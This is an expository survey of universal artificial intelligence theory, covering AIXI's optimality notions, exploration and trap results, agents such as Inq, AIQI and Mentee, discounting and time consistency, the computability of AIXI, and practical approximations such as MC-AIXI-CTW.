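Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. The agent can choose a safe action, which always yields a reward of 1/2, or a risky one, which yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. It has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action always yields 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from 0.

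At step 0, trying the risky action once and then taking the better action scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should experiment. Suppose it tries the risky action again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability of "never" is now 102/103. Any plan that starts with another try scores at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the risky action starts to yield reward at step 1,000,000, the gap is 1/2 at every later step, and the average gap also tends to 1/2.

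### What deterministic policies cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments if the discounting is computable. For example, suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next three steps carry 27% of the total weight, so playing down three times in a row reduces the value by at least 27%. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some step T. Now suppose a second environment is the same except that, after T, the third down in a row and every down after it give a reward of 1. The policy still never plays three downs in a row after T, so it gets the same rewards as before and its value stays at most 0.5, while playing only down has a value of 0.81.

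They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. As in Putnam's argument against computable predictors, the proof uses the policy to construct a world where it fails. This world gives reward 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise, so the policy's value is 1 below the optimal value at every step. A third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for agents that look ahead in proportion to their age. To rule out a hidden reward, such an agent might have to explore from step t to step 2t again and again, which would take up a fixed share of its life.

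For geometric discounting, where each reward counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It keeps a list of all computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the real one. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions. The share of its time spent on these bursts shrinks toward zero, but the bursts grow longer without limit. If there are two possible actions, a burst of at least ten actions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with any particular ten-step plan. There are infinitely many bursts, so the agent eventually tries every plan that could expose an error in its model.

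### Thompson sampling and regret

Leike and colleagues studied a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current Bayesian weights and follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discounted weight, before drawing again. In the example of the risky action, a Thompson agent whose last attempt failed at step 100 has about a 0.9% chance at step 1,000 of drawing an environment in which the action would already succeed. AIXI takes the same small probability into account and does not try the action, while the Thompson agent occasionally does.

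Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones, that contains the true environment. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon. In their counterexample, a two-step detour might lead to a high reward. After the first step the agent would do better to turn back, but it follows the plan to the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value therefore falls at least 0.045 below the optimal value infinitely often.

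An agent that is optimal in the long run can perform badly in the short run. Suppose that one slot machine always pays 0.99, and that one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses 10 compared with perfect play, while a Thompson sampling agent searches for the perfect machine and loses about 500.

Regret counts such losses from the first step. Over m steps, it is the best policy's expected total undiscounted reward minus the agent's. Regret is sublinear if the regret per step tends to 0 as m grows. This is impossible in the trap example, because one wrong action reduces the reward by 1 at every later step. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that if one agent behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy, while another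 follows the optimal policy throughout, the difference between their expected values from step t onwards tends to 0 as t grows.

Under this condition, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, as long as the discount weights are positive and never increase and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. But recoverability is a severe condition for an agent with geometric discounting. If undoing a mistake takes ten steps, those steps carry 65% of the remaining discount weight at a discount factor of 0.9, at any age. With a horizon that grows roughly like √t, they carry about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. The theorem also gives no rate at which the regret per step falls.

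### An agent with a strong guarantee

Whether a randomised policy could be strongly optimal remained open until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, described Inq, the "inquisitive" reinforcement learner. (They also credit the 2016 paper with a proof that Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but that paper explicitly left the question open.)

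Inq normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Occasionally it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps that maximises the expected change in its beliefs. The probability of such a step is proportional to the information Inq expects to gain from the expedition, up to a ceiling of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a three-step expedition, the ceiling is 1/36. Inq decides at random before each step, so it completes this expedition only if it chooses to take all three steps. This avoids the flaw in Thompson sampling because Inq never commits to a long detour.

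Inq's prior weights are 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), which fall slightly faster than usual, so the total information Inq can gain is finite. The expected gain from any expedition therefore tends to 0, and so does the probability of exploring. Inq eventually predicts the results of all plans of a given length almost correctly, including plans it rejects, and its gap tends to 0 with probability one in every computable environment.

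The proof requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues suspect, "tenuously", that no agent whose horizon grows without limit can be strongly optimal. Inq is incomputable, and they point out that any agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments must be. An approximation of Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling in a 10 × 10 grid world and better in a 20 × 20 one.

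### AIQI: optimality without a model of the world

AIXI, Inq and the Thompson agent all predict what the environment will do. Many practical reinforcement learning systems are model-free: they learn directly how good each action is. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments was a recurring open problem until Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, presented AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. It works as follows:

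1. The return of a step is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step and the H − 1 steps after it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M. With M = 10, a return of 0.537 becomes 0.5.
2. A Bayes mixture of many prediction rules gives a probability for each possible return, given the history and a candidate action.
3. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.

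The mixture learns from past returns, but each return is available only after a delay. If H = 3, the return of step 20 includes the rewards of steps 21 and 22, so it is still incomplete when AIQI acts at step 21. AIQI therefore inserts returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. With N = 5, the history for a prediction at step 21 contains the returns of steps 1, 6, 11 and 16, all of which are complete. AIQI has N such mixtures and uses them in turn.

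Choosing N larger than H leaves a buffer that the proof uses. With H = 3 and N = 5, AIQI's predictions at steps 21, 22 and 23 use only returns that are complete before step 21. Kim and Lee can therefore bound the errors on all hypothetical continuations of that length, including ones that AIQI would rarely choose. Random exploration gives each of these continuations a positive probability, so the mixture must become accurate on them too.

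The rest of the proof goes from single actions to whole plans. Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI almost always picks the action that is best given its own later behaviour, so changing one action gains little. The gap at any step is at most this one-step loss plus the expected gap at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ. Applying this inequality L times bounds the gap by a sum of small one-step losses plus a remainder of at most γ^L.

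Kim and Lee conclude that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that for any ε > 0, its gap eventually stays below ε if the parameters are suitable. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the values H = 66, M = 1,000, N = 104 and τ = 0.001 meet their conditions. They give no rate of convergence, and convergence could be very slow. The buffer covers continuations of 39 steps, and with two actions, the probability that AIQI produces a given continuation purely by random exploration is about 10^(−129).

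The main assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This condition is circular, because the returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which in turn depends on the mixture, but reflective oracles make it satisfiable. Kim and Lee also adapt the proof to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions, and so avoid the stronger assumptions of an earlier proof.

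AIQI's value under a universal mixture also comes within ε of AIXI's in the long run, but only on histories that AIQI produced itself. AIXI can take over from another agent and learn to act optimally from that agent's history, if any policy could. AIQI would instead learn which actions had high returns when the other agent chose all the actions that followed, and these may not be the best actions for AIQI.

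### The price of trying everything

These long-run notions all ignore how an agent got into its current position. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward forever is strongly optimal, because no policy could do better from that point. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because the trap might hide a large reward.

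Cohen and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem in 2020. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. They prove that, for a strongly optimal agent and any event, with probability one the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to bring its destruction about. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose all such opportunities without losing most of its other abilities.

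The proof first shows that in any situation that recurs forever, the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries one such plan only seven times. Another computable world is identical until the eighth attempt, which there leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never makes that attempt, so its gap in this other world does not tend to 0, which contradicts strong optimality. If the plan is fatal with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it tends to 0 as the attempts continue.

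A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. The Thompson agent and Inq try everything even if the environment contains a heaven. AIQI does too, because it takes random actions at a constant rate and so produces every finite sequence of actions infinitely often.

AIXI fails to be asymptotically optimal, as Orseau showed, because it stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward than it would gain. In a dangerous world, that is sensible. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a coauthor's childhood memory. He wondered whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, and so accepted that he might miss out forever. However, an agent this cautious has to rely on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can make it cautious about everything.

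Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0. The result requires a bounded horizon and a prior that gives positive weight to the mentor's policy, but the mentor need not be an expert. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's safety still depends on the mentor and, when Mentee acts on its own, on its prior.

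For environments with finitely many fully observable states, Vanessa Kosoy had proved a stronger result. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, an agent that only copies actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state has finite regret. That method fails in general environments, where the same state may never occur twice. Another option is to let a person veto dangerous actions, which interferes less with the agent. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the person can recognise the danger. But they think that in complex environments a mentor may avoid a fatal sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise it as fatal if the agent proposed it.

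## How should a universal agent weigh the future?

AIXI's formula adds up the rewards from the current step to step m, the last in the agent's life. If the designers know m, the agent should maximise this sum. But they seldom know it, because how long people run a system depends on how well it performs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter called the choice of m, the horizon, the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He was unsure whether any large and simple number, such as m = 2^(2^16), would do, or whether the choice would become a central problem.

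### Why an infinite lifetime fails

Letting m go to infinity to avoid the choice can produce an agent that never collects any reward. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and collecting it at step k yields k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on. With a lifetime of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m. As m grows, the wait gets longer, and an agent that follows the limit of these plans waits forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example of this kind.

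Maximising the long-run average reward doesn't help, because an agent that wastes its first million steps has the same long-run average as one that doesn't. The average may also not converge. If the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0 such that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the total weight from step t onwards. The value of a policy at step t is then the expectation of

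(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / Γₜ

The effective horizon is the smallest h for which at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next h steps, that is, Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≤ ε.

With geometric discounting at 0.99, the ratio Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ is 0.99^h. It first falls below 0.05 at h = 299, so at any age, 95% of the remaining weight lies in the next 299 steps. If the weights are instead 1/(t(t + 1)), each equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the weights from step t onward add up to Γₜ = 1/t and the ratio is t/(t + h). This reaches 0.05 at h = 19t, so the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

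| Weight of step t | Steps with 95% of the weight, from step 100 | The same from step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step 1,000,000, then 0 | about 950,000 | about 940,000 |
| 0.99^t | 299 | 299 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 70 | about 610 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about 10^40 | about 10^80 |

Hutter objected that geometric discounting only replaces one arbitrary time scale with another. For every fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. In 2006 he recommended weights of 1/t², which behave much like 1/(t(t + 1)). He compared the resulting agent to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. He had earlier favoured the weights 2^(−K(t)), whose horizon grows faster than any computable function. With those weights, designers who wanted a less patient agent could shrink the later rewards.

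Making the horizon proportional to age still requires choosing the constant of proportionality. With weights t^(−1−c), half of the remaining weight lies in about the next (2^(1/c) − 1)t steps, which is t for c = 1 but 1,023t for c = 0.1. An agent with this kind of horizon is also very impatient when young. In the single-reward example, an agent with weights 1/(t(t + 1)) collects 1/2 immediately, because step 1 carries half of the total weight. A geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits until step 3 and gets 3/4.

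The choice of discount weights matters less for judging long-run performance. Hutter proved that, for any weights that never increase, if the average reward and the discounted value at ever later steps both converge, they converge to the same number. But one may converge without the other. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, while the value under geometric discounting with factor 0.9 keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47. Under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the value also tends to 1/2.

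### Agents that change their plans

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. An agent can show the same reversal if the weight it gives a reward depends on how far away the reward is. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days, and the agent can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12. On day 0 it prefers the 15, because 15/13 is greater than 10/11, but on day 10 it prefers the 10, because 10 is greater than 15/3.

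| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/13 ≈ 1.15 | 15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | neither |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 |

The agent plans to wait and then doesn't, although it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which discounts prevent this. They let the agent use different weights at each age and write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives at step k to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment, its later selves agree with its earlier plans. This holds exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α(k) with

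d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition above is sufficient because multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. To see that it is also necessary, consider a choice between a reward on day 10 and a larger one on day 12. On day 0, the weight of day 12 is 11/13, or 0.85, of the weight of day 10. On day 10, the ratio is 1/3. The agent prefers to wait only if the ratio is above 10/15, or 0.67, so on day 0 it plans to wait, but on day 10 it takes the earlier reward. Whenever a ratio of weights changes with age, one can choose two rewards that put this threshold between the old and new ratios and so produce a reversal. Avoiding reversals therefore requires all the ratios to stay fixed, which is the condition above.

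The theorem extends a result that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. If the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, because each further step of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor. The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) are also consistent, because they are assigned to fixed dates. Whenever the agent decides, day 12 has 0.71 times the weight of day 10, so the agent always prefers to wait for the 15.

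A horizon that always covers the next two steps is inconsistent, and in the single-reward example it does as badly as an infinite lifetime. At every step, the agent can get slightly more by waiting one more step, so it never collects. Chess programs often search to a fixed depth, which is a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter suspect that this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward endless delay. They also proved that the loss from inconsistency, as judged at step 1, is small if the weights change little from step to step. Rounding a geometric discount, or cutting it off at a great depth, therefore does little harm.

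An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, in which no self gains by departing from the common policy, but there may be several. With the two-step horizon, the selves can agree to collect at odd steps, which yields 1/2 at step 1, or at even steps, which yields 2/3 at step 2. The definition of an equilibrium does not select the better one, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent discounts.

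### How the horizon affects what an agent can learn

Consistency does not constrain the weights d(1, t), but these weights determine which forms of asymptotic optimality an agent can achieve. The guarantees for Inq and for Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent rely on a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Kim and Lee extend their results on AIQI to weights that decay faster than some geometric sequence.

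Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend easily to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age. Lattimore later found an agent that is weakly optimal if its horizon grows steadily but more slowly than its age. If the horizon is proportional to age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, but Thompson sampling is still optimal in mean.

A short horizon can discourage exploration, however. A Bayes-optimal agent with geometric discounting can stay with the worse of two slot machines forever, because it benefits from a discovery only within its horizon. Suppose that exploring an environment thoroughly takes 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps always carry more than 99.99% of the remaining weight. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), they carry half of it if exploration starts at step 1,000 and 0.1% if it starts at step 1,000,000, so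 exploration eventually takes up almost none of the remaining weight. This is why Bayes-optimal agents with a growing horizon learn to act optimally in bandits and in ergodic Markov decision processes.

The early paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggested that a long enough horizon or a general enough prior would remove most problems of balancing exploration and reward. This is true in environments without traps, but in the class of all computable environments a long horizon makes the problem harder. Hutter ranked the horizon's influence on AIXI last in 2009, but it deserved a higher rank because the horizon determines which guarantees are possible.

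### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Discounting gives a weight to every future reward, but some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, so an agent must also assign a value to the probability lost when they stop.

When the probabilities of an agent's next percept sum to less than one, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of the agent's death, since an agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. They proved that the standard value function treats death exactly like entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change the agent's choice, which could not happen if the probabilities summed to one. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 0.6 forever and another ends the interaction. Their values are 0.6 and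 0, so the agent chooses the first. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the values become −0.4 and 0, and the agent chooses to end the interaction.

On this interpretation, AIXI also becomes overconfident. As long as it survives, the hypotheses that predicted its death lose weight, so its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path tends to 0, whatever the true risk is. It may still expect to die if it acts differently.

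Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the missing probability as ignorance instead. A program that stops may be a poor predictor of a world that goes on. On this reading, a semimeasure ν stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that ν gives it. To calculate an expected utility from such a set, they use an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

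∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is at least b. Probability that leaks away after some history counts towards this only if every continuation of the history has a utility of at least b.

For example, suppose that the lowest possible utility is 0.1, and that a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to a future with utility 0.8, 0.3 to one with utility 0.4, and 0.2 to stopping at once. Then ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 0.1, 0.8 for b between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.5 for b between 0.4 and 0.8. The integral is 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.54. An ordinary average that assigns the missing 0.2 the worst utility, 0.1, gives the same result. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows, so the agent is pessimistic.

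If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is equivalent to death. The two readings then agree, and Wyeth and Hutter recover the standard value function as a special case. The readings differ when 0 is not a possible reward or when rewards can be negative.

One example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

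| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The agent should play safe under the death interpretation, but action 2 is better under the ignorance interpretation, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step. Normalising the environment's probabilities removes the danger. When rewards are negative, the ignorance interpretation keeps the agent from switching to a preference for death. If rewards range from −1 to 0, for example, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent would rather accept a reward of −0.4 than end the interaction.

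Wyeth and Hutter use the same mathematics to extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility as precisely as one likes. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, as discounting does for rewards. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous, but the single reward that grows with waiting is not. Earlier proposals, such as Orseau's agents that seek knowledge instead of reward, are special cases.

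In this general setting, the designer can give any utility to a history that breaks off under the death reading, whereas under the ignorance reading it must get the utility of its worst continuation. This also makes the value easier to approximate by computer. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. But they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way of normalising might be better than either.

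## How close can a computable agent come?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, but incomputability comes in degrees. A computer can produce guesses that converge to the right answer for some incomputable quantities, which are called limit computable, but not for others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, require any ideal of intelligence to be at least limit computable, because otherwise no computer could approximate it.

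### Levels of incomputability

"Does program p ever halt?" asks whether there is a step at which p has halted. A computer that runs p will eventually confirm a yes but can never confirm a no. "Does p print infinitely many symbols?" is harder, because it asks whether, for every number n, there is a step by which p has printed n symbols. Each further switch between "for every" and "there is" can make a question harder, and logicians use the number of switches to sort questions into the arithmetical hierarchy. For numerical quantities, its levels are as follows:

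- Computable: a program calculates the quantity to any requested accuracy and then stops.
- Lower semicomputable: approximations only rise, as they do for M.
- Limit computable: guesses converge but may rise and fall, as they do for M's predictions and the normalised M. A computer could calculate these quantities exactly if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program halts.
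- Level 3: the computer needs a stronger oracle, which also decides whether programs that use the halting oracle halt. Level 4 needs a stronger one still.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) investigates which of the lower levels have universal priors and whether those priors converge.

One way to stop the leak in M is to drop every program that prints only finitely many symbols, but identifying those programs requires answering the harder of the two questions above. Leike and Hutter proved that, on some reference machines, the resulting mixture is not even limit computable. The mixture in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* also has no leak, but it is limit computable because its algorithm never has to decide which programs to drop.

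### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out upper bounds for several versions of the agent:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | level 3 | limit computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original value function | level 4 | level 3 |
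| AIXI with discounting, recursive value function | level 3 | limit computable |

Exact optimality is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than near-optimality because of ties. If two actions have different values, converging estimates eventually rank them correctly. If the values are equal, the estimates may swap order forever, and the agent then never settles on one action. An agent that tolerates a small loss can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin, such as 0.01. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

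The original value function adds another level because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original definition gives the first action a value of 0, so AIXI chooses the second. The recursive definition weights every reward by the probability of receiving it, so AIXI chooses the first. The two definitions agree when no hypothesis leaks probability, as in Wyeth's mixture.

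With the recursive definition, a near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, and its tolerance ε can shrink to 0 over time. Leike and Hutter had aimed for this, but it is a modest goal because the algorithm's guesses converge without anyone being able to tell when they are good enough to act on.

The same holds for a limit-computable agent they built from Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. Their agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. No computable deterministic policy has this property, so limit computability is the lowest level of the hierarchy at which it is possible.

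The lower bounds for AIXI have large gaps. No exactly optimal AIXI with discounting is computable on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the original value function and specially built machines. Their bounds leave open whether the exact AIXI with the recursive value function is limit computable. For near-optimal versions, they proved incomputability only on particular machines.

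Leike and Hutter's definitions also have a minor flaw. Let f(p) be 2^(−s) if program p halts after s steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running p for 20 steps gives f(p) to within a millionth, so f is computable in the usual sense. But their definition of a computable function requires a program that decides whether f(p) > q for every fraction q, and for q = 0 this is the halting problem. Their definition of upper semicomputable functions, which a computer can approximate from above, has the same flaw.

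In 2026 Wyeth and Hutter published an introduction to the arithmetic hierarchy for real-valued functions, which Wyeth announced in the post *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*. They intend it as a foundation for studying AIXI, whose value function combines many predictions through sums and products. Most of the results hold for both string and real inputs, but for real inputs Wyeth needed an extra assumption, called extensionality, and he is not sure that it is necessary.

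### Powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's theory has a short definition, but Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short computable program can be nearly as general. His predictors are programs that read the bits so far and always predict the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant.

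The proof is based on the program lengths in Putnam's construction. For a predictor p, the program that generates the sequence consists of p and a short instruction to flip each predicted bit, so p gets every bit wrong. If p has 10,000 bits and the instruction has 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,100 bits. Therefore p cannot learn all sequences of complexity up to 10,100 bits.

A predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then uses the output of the first one that fits the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs that print forever can print that many symbols.

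Despite the theorem, simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a random block of a million bits repeated forever. Legg described a single simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The theorem's complex predictors are needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to generate, so for any data that a real process could produce, the obstacle is computing time. After 50 bits, Legg's predictor runs about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or about 5 × 10^30 steps.

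Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental at some point, because a second theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about them. Suppose a consistent formal system could prove, for some large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all proofs and print the first such predictor. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to specify n, so the predictor would have a complexity of about log₂ n plus a constant, which contradicts the first theorem. No such proof can therefore exist for any predictor once n passes some threshold, which Legg put at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems and machines.

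### AIXItl: the best provable rating

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, also relies on proofs, but of a more modest kind. He introduced it together with AIXI in 2000. It considers programs of at most l bits and allows each of them t steps per cycle. Each program must output both an action and a rating, which is a number meant as a lower bound on the program's own expected future reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl then works as follows:

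1. Before its first action, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length for proofs that a program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs of at most l bits for which it finds one.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history. If a program has not finished after t steps, AIXItl gives it a rating of 0.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

AIXItl's rating is therefore at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. Without the proofs, a program could be chosen just by always printing the highest possible rating.

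However, a high rating is not the same as a high reward. Suppose program A has an expected reward of 0.65 and a provable rating of 0.60, while program B has an expected reward of 0.90 and a provable rating of 0.50. AIXItl follows A. It ignores an excellent chess program altogether if no short proof supports any rating for it. The computation is also far out of reach. Each cycle can take about 2^l × t steps, and for l = 100 there are about 10^30 programs to run. (A related method called Hutter search, for well-defined problems, avoids this exponential factor.)

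### The speed prior

AIXItl imposes a hard limit on running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gentler penalty in 2002 with his speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x.

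Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight in S by the same factor as adding one bit to its length. If a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, S assigns those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n². The total log loss is therefore at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 140 bits after a million symbols. The corresponding bound for M is 100 bits. The loss grows only logarithmically in n for any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n).

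Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for random data, provided that an efficient program can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. After n steps, the predictor's expected total loss is then at most about √(n log n) higher than that of someone who knows the true distribution.

The prior is computable because slow programs matter so little. All programs that need more than T steps to print x contribute at most 1/T to S(x), so a computer can stop after T steps and knows how large the error can be. But the probability of a long string may be tiny, so T may have to be enormous. Schmidhuber's prior is faster to compute because it penalises length twice:

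| | Variant by Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program of length ℓ that takes t steps | 2^(−ℓ)/t | about 2^(−2ℓ)/t |
| Time to compute the prior | doubly exponential | exponential |
| The same on sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | exponential | polynomial |
| Does it learn such sequences? | yes | yes |
| Does it learn random data with efficiently computable probabilities? | yes | open in 2016 |

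The double penalty also makes the last question hard. A typical record of 1,000 coin flips has no program much shorter than 1,000 bits, so Schmidhuber's prior gives it a probability of around 2^(−2,000), while the true probability is 2^(−1,000). The usual argument from log loss then fails, although the prior may still give heads and tails the correct relative probabilities. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time.

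### MC-AIXI-CTW: an agent that ran

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that a real computer could run. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both of AIXI's infeasible parts. It mixes over context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits, instead of over all programs. To plan, it samples possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search, trying promising actions more often than others, where AIXI would add up every possible future.

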